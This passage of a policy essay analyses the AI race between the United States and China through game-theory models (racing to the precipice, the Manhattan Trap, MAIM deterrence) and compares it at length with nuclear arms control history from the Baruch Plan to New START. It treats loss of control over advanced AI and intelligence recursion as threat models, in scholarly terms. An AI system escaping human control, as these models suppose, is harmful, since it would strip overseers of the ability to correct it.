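In this game, states can only race or show restraint, but real developers can also choose how careful to be. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models that choice. Each team is assigned a random capability between 0 and a maximum called μ, and picks a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds the AI. If the winner's safety level is 0.7, there is a 70 percent chance that the AI works and a 30 percent chance of disaster.

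A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − e, where e measures enmity. At zero enmity, a team does not care who wins, while at an enmity of 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

In the first case, no team knows how capable any team is, including itself. Cutting safety slightly improves a team's chance of winning but also makes it more likely that winning ends in disaster. Each team therefore chooses a safety level of μ/(en), where e is the level of enmity and n is the number of teams, or full safety if that figure is above 1. With μ at 1, two completely hostile teams each choose a safety level of one half, so the chance of disaster is 50 percent. Halving the enmity reduces that chance to zero. With five completely hostile teams, it would be 80 percent.

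In the model, information about rivals makes disaster more likely. When all teams know one another's capabilities, the strongest team always wins, and its safety level is its lead over the second team divided by the enmity, so a smaller lead makes it less careful. For two hostile teams and the same μ, the chance of disaster rises from one half to two thirds. At half the enmity, it rises from zero to about 42 percent. Teams that know only their own capability also take more risks than teams that know nothing.

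National framing would enter this model mainly through enmity. Rendall and colleagues quote a warning by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang that recalls the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red". Officials who think that way about AI have an enmity close to 1 in the model, and might accept a double-digit chance of losing control of AI rather than fall behind.

The result about information partly conflicts with Kreps, who thinks that states miscalculate because they are unsure of a rival's capabilities, intentions and limits. In the model, learning a rival's capabilities adds to the danger. The model doesn't cover uncertain intentions, because it assumes the teams already know how much they dislike one another. Kreps is also mostly worried about war, while Armstrong and colleagues are mostly worried about accidents. A satellite photograph that reveals a rival's weakness could calm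 a frightened government, while a leaked test score that shows the rival is a month behind could lead a government to cancel its own safety tests. Armstrong and colleagues mention keeping some knowledge secret as a possible remedy, but concede that secrecy can make agreements harder to reach. They are more confident about building trust and merging teams.

### Is the race with China real?

As early as 2018, in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh considered the risks of both the race narrative and an actual race, including corner-cutting on safety and a greater chance of conflict. They also looked for ways to describe AI development that would encourage collaboration.

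Ó hÉigeartaigh went further in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025). Rendall and colleagues quote his conclusion that the story of China racing America to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, "is almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". He has since argued, in *China isn’t racing to artificial general intelligence — but U.S. companies are*, that Beijing cares more about long-term development. Transformer's article supports him by noting that China's main AI plan does not mention AGI, but the article's author is writing a paper with him, so these are not independent findings. The heads of several Chinese companies do say they want to build AGI.

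Many people who promote the idea of an AI race gain from it. Opponents of a 2024 California bill on AI safety testing, with funding from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, warned that it would "let China take the lead on AI". In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025) coined the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the belief that a country must give up safety oversight to win the race. A commercial motive is a good reason to check a claim, but it does not make the claim false. Abiri himself accepts that AI poses real national security challenges.

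Arbel and Tokson think talk of a race helps create one, because each country's investment looks aggressive to the other. They also doubt that anyone can win, since knowledge about AI spreads quickly. OpenAI released o1, its first model trained to reason at length before answering, in September 2024 and kept its methods secret, but the Chinese company DeepSeek had a comparable model four months later. Arbel and Tokson acknowledge that some technological leads have lasted for decades, as with stealth aircraft and the most advanced chipmaking machines, but those leads depend on manufacturing skills that are much harder to copy.

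The opposing view is that the competition is real and that pretending otherwise would be dangerous. An analyst at the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, doubts that superintelligence would bring a decisive advantage but still judges that China is behind, but "not by years". A 2026 Hoover Institution working paper describes two "barely controlled" races, one between companies and the other between the superpowers. Kreps argues that denying countries' rapid progress leaves them unprepared for a crisis, and that moving faster in the open would be safer than a long period of uncertainty. Her argument depends on governments being able to see one another's progress, which a race tends to prevent.

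In 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, offered another reason to race. He wanted the United States to build a lead so that it could use part of that lead to work on safety. Armstrong and colleagues' model partly supports him, because teams with bigger leads take more precautions. But teams in the model get their capability by luck, without having to cut corners. Rendall and colleagues add that Aschenbrenner's plan works only if China doesn't attack first and Washington cares about safety once it is ahead, and they doubt that the Trump administration does.

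Some of this disagreement is about what "race" means. Chinese and American companies clearly compete over products and chips, and both countries' militaries want better AI, but none of that means Beijing is sprinting to superintelligence. The missile gap suggests that governments should find out what a rival is doing rather than assume a race or simply deny one.

Whether China is racing may also have changed since the critics began writing. If race talk pushes a rival into racing, the claim that China is not racing becomes less reliable the longer the talk goes on. China's latest five-year plan, released in March 2026, mentions exploring paths to general AI, in cautious terms that Transformer reads as a lack of commitment to any particular approach. An American official who already believed China was racing could easily read the same sentence as proof.

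## How national self-interest can favour restraint

A government that cares only about its own country can still have good reasons to limit AI. Terrorists might use the technology against its citizens, its own engineers might lose control of a system, or its attempt to get ahead might provoke a rival to attack. Several writers have argued for restraint on these grounds.

### Safeguards that protect other countries too

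The most modest of these arguments relies on positive linkage, as when one state's safeguards against biological weapons also protect its neighbors. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells suggest safeguards in AI models and tighter screening of synthetic DNA orders. They point out that cyberattacks and loss of control also threaten individual states as well as the world. Rival governments also share an interest in keeping their monopoly on the use of force, which AI would threaten if it gave small groups the means to do great damage.

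A state can direct its own agencies more easily than it can open multilateral talks, so Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells think governments could reasonably start at home and then negotiate agreements on whatever they cannot handle alone. States gave up biological weapons in roughly that order.

Model weights are the numbers that a model learns in training, and anyone who copies them has the model. If Washington made American companies guard their weights against Chinese spies, terrorists would also find the weights harder to steal. This would protect other countries too, but it would not be restraint because, like an export control, it sets no limit on what the state itself builds.

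Linkage turns negative when governments care more about beating each other than about the dangers they share. If one government seems close to a transformative system, others may consider attacking its data centers. According to Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells, the outcome depends on how dangerous governments think AI is, how hostile they think their rivals are, and how much they expect to gain by winning.

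How much a safeguard slows development probably matters as well. Safeguards against biological weapons barely slow a developer down, so a government can require them and still try to win. Guarding against loss of control could mean holding back the most capable systems, which a racing government least wants to do. University of Technology Sydney's *The US and China cannot slow the AI race* (2026) keeps to safety measures that are compatible with racing. It argues that the United States has a national security interest in making AI safer even if it neither trusts China nor slows its own development.

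### The Manhattan Trap

In November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a program modeled on the Manhattan Project to race to AGI. A month later, Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argued that the usual reasons for such a race are also reasons to avoid it. They did not try to show that those reasons were sound. They accepted them for the sake of argument and asked what else would follow:

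1. The first state to build superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage, even over a rival with nuclear weapons.
2. States are rational, put their own survival first, and understand what superintelligence could do.
3. A rival would therefore see a project nearing completion as a threat to its existence, and might start a war to stop it.
4. A system able to defeat the strongest armies would also endanger the state that built it, if that state lost control.
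5. Whoever controlled the system would have the same advantage over their own country's institutions as over foreign armies.
6. Each state would therefore prefer that nobody built superintelligence, and would race only if it expected the other to do so.

Advocates of a race already assume the first two statements, and Katzke and Futerman derive the rest from them. They consider three ways the United States might race without provoking an attack. Its rivals might not realise how important superintelligence is, but then the United States would have nobody to race. It might keep the project secret, but a project of that size would be very hard to hide. Or its rivals might still expect to win, but then the race would be too close to leave anyone time for safety.

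Better security does not solve this problem. If foreign spies can steal the weights, the United States loses its lead, but if they cannot, rivals have more reason to attack. Guarding the weights might therefore make war more likely, although Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells count it as good for everyone. Katzke and Futerman cite a war game in which the states that were behind regularly turned to military force.

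The link between military advantage and loss of control depends on how fast AI improves. If it improved gradually, other states could keep up or intervene, so a decisive advantage would probably require a sudden leap. That leap would also leave the least time to work out how to control the system.

Katzke and Futerman call the resulting situation a trust dilemma. It is better known as a stag hunt, after two hunters who can catch a stag only together but can each catch a rabbit alone. In Katzke and Futerman's example, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. Each state therefore does best to match its rival, as in the middle case of the earlier two-state game. Boris Babic and Brian Wong, writing in Fortune (2026), think competition between the United States and China looks more like a stag hunt than a race.

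These numbers also show how much trust a state needs in order to hold back. If it thinks its rival will hold back with probability p, holding back is worth 10p on average and racing is worth 1 + p, so holding back is better whenever p is above one in nine. This supports Katzke and Futerman's claim that inspections could be far from perfect and still make an agreement possible.

The result depends on how bad it is for a state to hold back alone. If that outcome is worth −20 instead of 0, a state must be about 72 percent sure that its rival will also hold back before restraint is the better choice. A government that fears subjugation might well assign a value that low. Katzke and Futerman could answer that a shared race might end just as badly. If it is also worth −20, any chance that the rival will hold back is enough to favour restraint.

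They themselves give an example of a rational state that builds superintelligence despite the danger. Suppose the United States sees a 10 percent chance of losing control of its own system, and a 20 percent chance that China will build one if the United States does not, leading to either loss of control or Chinese dominance. If the United States considers these outcomes equally bad, it will build the system. An agreement that cut the risk from China below 10 percent would reverse the decision.

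### Which premise is weakest?

Critics could dispute the assumption that superintelligence would give a state a decisive military advantage. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Fearon argues that even a state with an enormous lead in AI could not safely invade a nuclear-armed rival, partly because it could never test a disarming strike under real conditions. But if he is right, the main reason for racing to superintelligence disappears along with Katzke and Futerman's argument against it. The wish for a general technological lead over China would remain, and they recognize this as the dominant view in American politics. They think a country can pursue that lead without racing to superintelligence, so their argument does little to discourage pursuing it.

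The sixth statement is weaker, because it assumes that each state would rather see nobody win than win alone. Leaders would prefer that only if they thought a race would probably end in war, loss of control or the ruin of their own political system. Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely loss of control is. A president who trusted engineers to keep AI under control and expected China to back down could accept every assumption behind the race and still prefer to win it. The danger to the country's institutions may not deter such a president either, since the people who decide whether to race could be the ones who gain power.

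If leaders do prefer winning alone, the situation is a prisoner's dilemma. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) models the United States and China this way. In the model, cooperation brings the most economic growth, but the two states sabotage each other if the game is played only once.

The Lowy Institute raises a different objection, that states will race even toward a probable catastrophe because certain defeat looks worse. This reasoning is compatible with a trust dilemma, in which a state races if it expects its rival to race. A government could respond by finding ways to check whether its rival is racing. Inspections alone would help much less in Root's single-round game, where a state gains from sabotage even when it knows its rival is cooperating.

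### Deterring a bid for dominance

The prospect of an attack by rivals might deter states from starting a project to build superintelligence. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, call this mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM. They expect that if a state makes an aggressive bid for sole control of superintelligence, rivals will disable its project before it is finished. The name recalls mutual assured destruction. Nuclear deterrence threatens retaliation after an attack, but under MAIM a state would act first, against a project it saw as an imminent danger.

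This works only if governments can tell a bid for dominance from ordinary AI development. Hendrycks and his co-authors propose an "intelligence recursion" as the main warning sign. In such a recursion, AI systems carry out AI research with no people involved, so a small lead could quickly become a very large one. Governments would watch for it through espionage at first and later through inspections.

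The threat has to be believable and limited. *Superintelligence Strategy* describes a ladder of responses, from covert interference to open attack, which gives the other side chances to back down. It recommends building data centers far from cities, so that an attack on one would kill fewer people. Each government also has to believe that its rival can detect a dangerous project, would act against it, and would leave a harmless one alone. Hendrycks and colleagues regard the standoff as a way to keep the peace until states have something more stable.

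A government that limits its own program to avoid an attack is still showing restraint, even though it acts out of fear. Under MAIM, therefore, hostility between nations, which usually encourages racing, becomes a reason to slow down.

In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Oscar Delaney, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, estimates how likely this is. He gives a 70 percent probability that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States built superintelligence alone. If so, he thinks it 60 percent likely that China would do enough to delay the American program by at least six months, and if it did, 60 percent likely that the United States would back down rather than risk a world war. The chance of all three is about 25 percent. These numbers are one person's guesses, but they show that the full sequence can be unlikely even if each step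 is more likely than not.

### Objections to MAIM

Detection is probably the hardest problem. Jason Ross Arnold, in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), notes that governments can count chips and data centers but can easily miss a better algorithm. DeepSeek surprised American officials in January 2025 with a model that needed far less hardware than its American counterparts. Washington might see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service, mistake this for a superintelligence project and attack, or it might overlook a real project. Each side would also know that the other might strike on poor information, which gives both a reason to strike early.

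Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that these dangers come from the race to superintelligence and would exist without MAIM. They also think recursive self-improvement by AI would take months or years to produce superintelligence, which would give rivals time to react. Their first point is fair if MAIM is compared with an unmanaged race, but it does not show that governments could see each other's AI projects well enough to make the threats safe.

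In *Refining MAIM* (2025), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that favors an international halt to advanced AI, David Abecassis points out a circularity in the plan. States are supposed to use the threat of an attack to obtain inspections, but without inspections they may not know when to carry out the threat. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that intelligence agencies already spy on foreign laboratories, most of which have poor security. States could begin with what their spies can see and add inspections later, once they have a strong reason to want them.

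Critics also doubt that there is any clear line to defend. AI can take over a laboratory's research gradually, which Abecassis compares to "salami slicing", in which an aggressor advances in steps too small to justify a response. Hendrycks and Khoja think ambiguity can also deter. American generals have hinted at a nuclear response to a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure, without saying how destructive, and nobody has taken down the American power grid. But everyone would notice a blackout, whereas a laboratory could move from mostly to fully automated research without its own managers being sure when. Abecassis would move the line much earlier, to the making of advanced chips or the concentration of computing power, and accepts that this would delay some of AI's benefits.

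Even a well-timed attack might achieve too little. In the tabletop exercises that Abecassis describes, the American and Chinese teams often sabotaged each other's projects, and both kept going at a slower pace. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) likewise predicts that deterrence will slow AI rather than stop it for good. The threat of a delay is unlikely to deter a government that believes it is close to dominating the world. Rivals would then have to threaten something worse, such as attacks on targets unrelated to AI, which would increase the risk of a wider war.

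Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM would be useful even if it only slowed a determined rival and pushed it toward less dangerous methods. They also reject the charge by Iskander Rehman and colleagues at the RAND Corporation that threatening sabotage is "unilateral and coercive". They see the state that bids for total dominance as the aggressor. Its rivals may agree, but the sabotaged state almost certainly would not, and it would decide whether to retaliate. Peter Wildeford and Delaney add in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that rules of engagement are much less settled for AI than for nuclear weapons.

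### Vulnerability or resilience?

MAIM requires AI projects to remain vulnerable, and Hendrycks and Khoja advise states against protecting them in ways that rivals would see as a drastic escalation. *Against racing to AGI* explains that if states made their projects very resistant to cyberattack and other sabotage, only the threat of missile strikes would be left, which would make a crisis far more dangerous.

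Some RAND researchers prefer the opposite approach of making AI infrastructure more resilient. Frelinger and Mueller (2026) argue for this in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, though they agree that an all-out race would endanger the United States. The idea draws on the Cold War, when each superpower could safely wait in a crisis if its forces could survive a first strike. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, proposes combining resilience with mutual restraint and assurances instead of threatening preventive war.

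Resilience would help most if it made a government confident of surviving a rival's breakthrough, because that government would have less reason to race or attack. But a state could also protect its laboratories thoroughly and then seek dominance from behind those defenses. Resilience amounts to restraint only if the state also limits what it builds, and its rival would probably want proof of those limits.

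### Is restraint rational for both countries?

In November 2026, two articles on the website Just Security argued that restraint serves each country's own interests. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, argue that mutual restraint in developing the most advanced AI is the rational choice for both the United States and China. This is a stronger claim than saying that mutual restraint would leave both better off, which is also true in a prisoner's dilemma.

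Mutual restraint can be rational for each state in two main ways. Winning alone may be worth less to it than a world in which both hold back, as in Katzke and Futerman's trust dilemma. Or the two states may face the choice repeatedly, so that whichever cheats loses more from the other's response than it gained. In both cases, each state needs a way to find out what the other is doing. Martin and Kelly's second article, *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, is therefore essential to the argument, because it argues that states can limit the development and deployment of advanced AI in ways that independent auditors can check.

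Wagman (2026) also argues, in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, that restraint makes sense only if each side is confident that the other is also under constraint. That confidence could come from warning signs that both governments agree on in advance and brakes that they can enforce, even if they do not trust each other.

Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, oppose AI arms control agreements altogether. They note that AI could greatly increase a state's power, which is why the United States and China are investing so much in it. The more power AI offers, the more a state loses by holding back while a rival cheats. But by Katzke and Futerman's reasoning, it also gives the rival more reason to go to war over a project it cannot match.

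Simple games usually give both sides the same payoffs, but the United States is ahead of China in AI. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argues that China will not accept a deal that leaves it permanently in second place, and that the United States will need to apply pressure to get a mutual deal. If both countries stopped where they are, the United States would keep its lead, so officials in Beijing could agree that a race is dangerous and still see a proposal to freeze it as an American attempt to win.

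## How nuclear weapons were raced and then limited

In the first attempt to control nuclear weapons, the United States offered in 1946 to put atomic energy under an international authority, on terms that let it keep its own bombs until late in the process. The Soviet Union refused, partly because it feared that the United States only wanted to stay ahead. Over the next four decades the two countries built tens of thousands of warheads. From 1963 onward they also signed a series of treaties limiting these weapons, although each still regarded the other as its main enemy.

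### The attempt at international control

Before anyone had built an atomic bomb, scientists in many countries understood how much it might change, as Ord notes in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (2022). The Danish physicist Niels Bohr, who joined the Allied project in 1943, expected other countries to learn the secret soon. He therefore wanted the Americans and British to tell the Soviet Union about the bomb before it was ready, and to propose joint control while the three were still allies. He put this to Churchill and Roosevelt in 1944, but they decided to keep the secret and have him watched. In June 1945 a committee of Chicago scientists under James Franck warned that a surprise attack on Japan would start an arms race and make any later agreement much harder to reach.

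The argument gained official support after Hiroshima. Henry Stimson, the outgoing Secretary of War, urged President Truman to approach Moscow directly. In January 1946, the UN General Assembly's first resolution set up a commission to plan the elimination of atomic weapons.

The American proposal began as a report by a group under Dean Acheson of the State Department and David Lilienthal, who ran the Tennessee Valley Authority. Their advisers, Oppenheimer among them, thought that inspectors alone could not police a ban. A plant that enriches uranium for power stations can also enrich it for bombs, so inspectors would have to guess what its owners intended. The Acheson-Lilienthal report proposed instead that an international authority own the uranium mines and run every dangerous plant. Any government that ran its own enrichment plant would break the rules, whatever it said the plant was for.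 The authority would also spread its plants among many countries, so that if one government seized those on its soil, the others would have warning and plants on their own soil.

Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the plan, partly to reassure Congress. Baruch added swift punishment for violators and insisted that no country could use its Security Council veto to escape it. In June 1946 he told the UN commission that it had to choose "between the quick and the dead", meaning the living and the dead. Lewis-Jones quotes this line in his case against nuclear weapons. Five days after Baruch's speech, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed instead that states first sign a ban on making, holding or using atomic weapons and destroy all existing ones within three months. Controls would come afterward, and the veto would stay.

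Each side asked the other to go first, and the order mattered because the process might stop halfway. If the American plan had broken down, the United States would still have had its bombs, while the Soviet Union would have held back its own program and shown foreigners its uranium deposits and industrial sites, which the American air force could then have targeted. If the Soviet plan had broken down, the United States would have destroyed its bombs without learning anything about Soviet laboratories, and the Soviet army would still have been in central Europe. American engineers would still have known how to make more bombs, so the loss would probably have been smaller than Washington feared, but few senators would have voted for the Soviet plan.

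Events that year made trust harder. In February, Canada revealed that a Soviet spy ring had been collecting atomic secrets, and on July 1, just after the talks began, the United States tested a bomb at Bikini Atoll. The commission approved the Baruch Plan in December by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan could not proceed without Soviet consent. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949.

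The evidence is mixed on whether the American offer was sincere. *The Bomb, the Hubris, and the Spectre* (2026), a personal essay on the scientists, politicians and soldiers of the period, argues that the United States had to stop both allies and enemies from getting the bomb to keep its dominant position. A law Congress passed in 1946 supports this reading, because it cut off atomic cooperation even with Britain, which had helped to build the weapon. But the original report did propose giving up the monopoly eventually, which suggests that preserving it was not the only aim.

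A fairer plan might have failed anyway. Stalin had ordered a crash program within weeks of Hiroshima, and the historian David Holloway thinks Stalin would have wanted his own bomb even if the Americans had told him about theirs sooner. Baruch spoke of the survival of mankind, but his terms came from fear of a rival, which is the pattern Sears described.

### Why the decision was so hard to undo

*Macrosecuritisation failure and technological lock-in* (2026), an article in the *European Journal of International Relations*, builds on Sears and gives two explanations for why governments adopted the bomb and then kept it.

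One reason limits came late is that people did not agree on the threat while control was still easy. Many scientists and some politicians wanted international control or a world government, but Truman was only half persuaded, and Stalin seems never to have considered it. By the time most people saw the danger, armies, industries and alliances depended on the weapons. The British scholar David Collingridge described this problem, now called the Collingridge dilemma, in which a technology is easiest to control before anyone knows what harm it will do.

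In 1946, skeptics had reasonable grounds to doubt that nuclear weapons could end civilization. The United States had about nine bombs, enough to ruin several cities. By 1960 it had more than eighteen thousand warheads, many of them hydrogen bombs.

Walker (2020), in *On Nuclear Embeddedness and (Ir)Reversibility*, describes how nuclear arsenals become entrenched. A state builds factories and bases, writes the weapons into its military plans, and provokes rivals into responses that seem to justify having them. Citizens come to associate the weapons with national standing. Officials develop a story about why deterrence works, and anyone who challenges it risks losing a say in nuclear policy. Other governments come to accept the arsenal as a fact. Walker notes that several states have abandoned programs before completing them, but that no fully fledged nuclear weapon state has given up its arsenal.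 He does not count South Africa, which made seven warheads and dismantled them, because its weapons had never become entrenched in this way. The distinction is defensible, but it makes his claim harder to disprove.

The article's other explanation is deterrence itself. Many people believe that nuclear weapons make major wars rarer but far worse when they happen. If, for illustration, the chance of nuclear war were 0.5 percent a year, a president with a four-year term would face a risk of about 2 percent, which may look tolerable beside the risk of an ordinary war with a rival. The chance would be 39 percent over a century and 92 percent over five centuries. Each generation gets most of the benefit of deterrence while its descendants bear most of the expected harm, so each is tempted to rely on it.

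In *Nuclear war as a predictable surprise*, Rendall (2022) calls deterrence a "front-loaded good" for this reason. He had already argued in *Nuclear weapons and intergenerational exploitation* that deterrence exploits future generations if it works as well as its defenders claim. The public does not seem to be making this calculation consciously. In surveys, many Americans and Russians say that a nuclear war could well kill them, yet few list it among their country's biggest problems. Howard Schuman and his colleagues suggested in 1986 that people saw nuclear war as a worry for the distant future and one they could do nothing about.

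The claim that catastrophe is certain in the long run depends on the yearly risk staying above some minimum. If the risk began at 1 percent and halved every ten years, the chance of a nuclear war at any time in the future would be only about 18 percent. Whether governments can keep lowering the risk like that is an open question, but that possibility means measures short of abolition could matter a great deal. Lock-in is also a much better explanation for why the weapons still exist than for why there are now so many fewer of them.

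### Limits as a form of defense

In *Strategy and Arms Control* (1961), the American strategists Thomas Schelling and Morton Halperin described arms control as military cooperation between potential enemies, meant to make war less likely, less destructive if it came, and cheaper to prepare for. States might pursue these aims by having fewer weapons or different ones.

They worried most about a crisis in which each side thought it would do better by striking first. Hiding missiles in submarines reduces that danger, but building defenses around cities can increase it. A state with good defenses might hope to destroy most of its enemy's missiles in a surprise attack and intercept the few that remained. Fearing this, the enemy might strike first.

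Under this reasoning, officials still sought to protect the nation and still saw the Soviet Union as the adversary. But they now also feared war itself, which they could make less likely only with Soviet help. A general could therefore support a treaty without becoming any less suspicious of Moscow.

In 1992 the political scientist Emanuel Adler traced how these ideas spread. A small community of strategists and scientists, many of them at the RAND Corporation, Harvard and MIT, developed the theory in the late 1950s, and some of them joined the Kennedy administration. Members of the community also presented their arguments to Soviet scientists, at the Pugwash conferences and elsewhere. The Soviet leadership was hard to convince. When Robert McNamara, the Secretary of Defense, told Premier Alexei Kosygin in 1967 that missile defenses would intensify the arms race, Kosygin was indignant because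 he saw nothing wrong with defending his own people. Five years later the Soviet Union signed a treaty that restricted such defenses.

Adler's account explains what the treaty contained better than it explains why Moscow signed when it did. By about 1970 the Soviet Union had caught up with the United States in long-range missiles, so a freeze would no longer leave it behind. The Soviet Union also had reason to fear that the Americans would build better defenses. The experts gave both governments a way to see limits as useful, but the Soviet Union probably had to reach equality before it would act on the idea.

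### Three inspections or seven

The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 made talks on banning nuclear tests more urgent. Daley recounts in *Proving the Negative* (2026) that in early 1963 Khrushchev was offering three on-site inspections a year and the United States was asking for seven. Seismologists could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, so inspectors would have to visit some of the doubtful sites, but they could also use those visits to spy.

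Both numbers were political judgments about how much doubt a government could accept, and neither rested on a technical finding. Kennedy needed two thirds of the Senate, where critics warned that the Soviets would cheat. Khrushchev thought American negotiators had hinted they would settle for about three inspections, and he felt deceived when they asked for more. The two sides also disagreed about inspection procedures and the wording of the treaty, so agreeing on five inspections might not have saved the talks.

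The treaty of August 1963 banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but left out underground tests because they were the hardest to verify. This allowed the United States and the Soviet Union to carry out more than a thousand tests underground and use them to develop new warheads, including ones small enough for a single missile to carry several. States did not agree on a comprehensive ban until 1996, and it has never entered into force.

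The danger was described both as one shared by all people and as a threat to the nation, and both descriptions played a part in the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963. Parents had learned that fallout was putting radioactive strontium into milk and children's teeth. Kennedy appealed to that common fear in a speech in June, reminding Americans that they and the Russians breathed the same air. The Joint Chiefs of Staff accepted the treaty on national grounds, and made a vigorous program of underground testing one of their conditions. The treaty was a real restraint and did a lot for public health, but it hardly slowed the arms race. The world's nuclear arsenal roughly doubled between 1963 and its peak.

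### What the treaties limited

Governments later found it easier to limit things they could count from a distance.

| Agreement | What it limited | How states checked | What became of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Partial Test Ban Treaty (1963)** | Tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water | Their own detectors | Still in force |
| **Non-Proliferation Treaty (1968)** | The spread of nuclear weapons to more states | International inspections, mainly in states without the weapons | Still in force, but weakening |
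| **SALT I interim agreement (1972)** | Launchers for long-range missiles | Satellites | Expired in 1977 |
| **ABM Treaty (1972)** | Defenses against long-range missiles | Satellites | The United States withdrew in 2002 |
| **INF Treaty (1987)** | Ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km | Satellites and on-site inspections | The United States withdrew in 2019 |
| **New START (2010)** | Deployed long-range warheads, launchers and bombers | Satellites, inspections and exchanges of data | Expired in February 2026 |

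In 1963, Kennedy feared that fifteen to twenty-five countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Nine have them today, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty is probably part of the reason there aren't more. According to Walker, though, the treaty's recognition of five nuclear powers also helped entrench their arsenals.

The 1972 agreements came out of SALT, the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks. They avoided the dispute of 1963 because each side could now photograph the other's missile silos from orbit, and each promised not to interfere with the other's satellites. But satellite photographs could not show how many warheads were inside a missile, and this shaped what the two governments were willing to limit. The interim agreement froze launchers but not warheads, and the competition shifted to warheads as both sides fitted several to each missile.

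The INF Treaty, on intermediate-range nuclear forces, went much further. The United States and the Soviet Union destroyed nearly 2,700 missiles, and each let the other's inspectors monitor the gates of a missile factory, which Khrushchev would not have accepted. People still disagree about why the two countries agreed to the treaty. Supporters of military pressure credit the American missiles that NATO deployed in Europe from 1983, which gave Moscow a reason to bargain. Others credit the protests against those missiles, or the new Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev, who wanted to cut military spending and worried about nuclear war. President Reagan had come to share that worry, and in 1985 he and Gorbachev declared that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought.

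The largest cuts came after the hostility had faded. *Status of World Nuclear Forces* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2025, updated in 2026) estimates that the world total fell from about 70,300 warheads in 1986 to 12,187 at the start of 2026, a drop of 83 percent. Most of the reduction took place in the 1990s, though officials often credit recent arms control agreements. Some of it needed no treaty. In 1991 George H. W. Bush and Gorbachev each announced that they would withdraw thousands of short-range weapons, and neither asked for inspections.

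The Cold War treaties did less than their reputation suggests. They restrained particular weapons and gave officials on both sides practice dealing with each other, which probably made the later cuts easier to arrange. But while the two states remained enemies, the treaties mostly capped the arsenals or redirected the competition. Deep cuts had to wait until leaders stopped treating the other country as a threat to their survival.

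### The nuclear taboo

No state has used a nuclear weapon in war since August 1945. Nina Tannenwald, an American political scientist, argued in *The Nuclear Taboo* (2007) that fear of retaliation cannot fully explain this. The United States did not use nuclear weapons in Korea, Vietnam or the 1991 Gulf War, although none of its opponents on the battlefield had them. Tannenwald concluded that using them had become morally unacceptable, and gave much of the credit to antinuclear campaigners and states without the bomb. If she is right, the people who tried to treat the bomb as a concern for all humanity had more influence than the failure of the Baruch Plan suggests.

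Some of the best evidence that the taboo on using nuclear weapons constrained leaders comes from those who disliked it. In 1953 President Eisenhower and his Secretary of State, John Foster Dulles, agreed in private that they would somehow have to destroy the taboo, because it was depriving the United States of a weapon it had paid for.

Critics offer other explanations for non-use. During the Korean War, the American stockpile was small, commanders wanted to save it for a war in Europe, and the Soviet Union might have intervened. T. V. Paul describes a tradition of non-use rather than a taboo, based on states' concern for their reputations and their fear of setting a precedent. Such a tradition might give way if using the weapon became attractive enough, whereas a true taboo should hold even then. No event has yet clearly tested which of the two exists.

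Surveys suggest that the public's aversion to using nuclear weapons is fairly weak. In a study published in 2013, Daryl Press, Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino asked Americans how they would destroy a terrorist laboratory. About one in five preferred a nuclear strike when it was no more likely to succeed than a conventional one, but about half did when it was twice as likely. In a later survey by Sagan and Valentino, close to 60 percent approved of a nuclear attack on an Iranian city to avoid the deaths of 20,000 American soldiers in an invasion. These results are evidence against the idea that most citizens would rule out nuclear use on principle. They are weaker evidence about presidents and generals, who have to deal with the consequences and whose decisions were Tannenwald's main subject.

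Even a strong taboo on using nuclear weapons would leave states free to build as many as they liked. The taboo is also in tension with deterrence, which requires a government to threaten something it is supposed to find unthinkable. Walker observes that nuclear states have internalized the taboo in practice while routinely denying it.

### After New START

New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear forces, expired on February 5, 2026. It had capped each side at 1,550 deployed long-range warheads, but Russia had suspended its participation in 2023, and the two countries had stopped exchanging data. Lewis and Stein (2026), in *(Just Like) New START is Over*, describe a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months while the two sides discussed a successor.

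Six months later, negotiations had still not begun. Moscow had offered to keep the main limits (Kommersant, *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего*, 2026), but Washington wanted a better agreement that included China. In September the Kremlin's spokesman said that talks should have begun "yesterday" (DeCamp, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'*, 2026).

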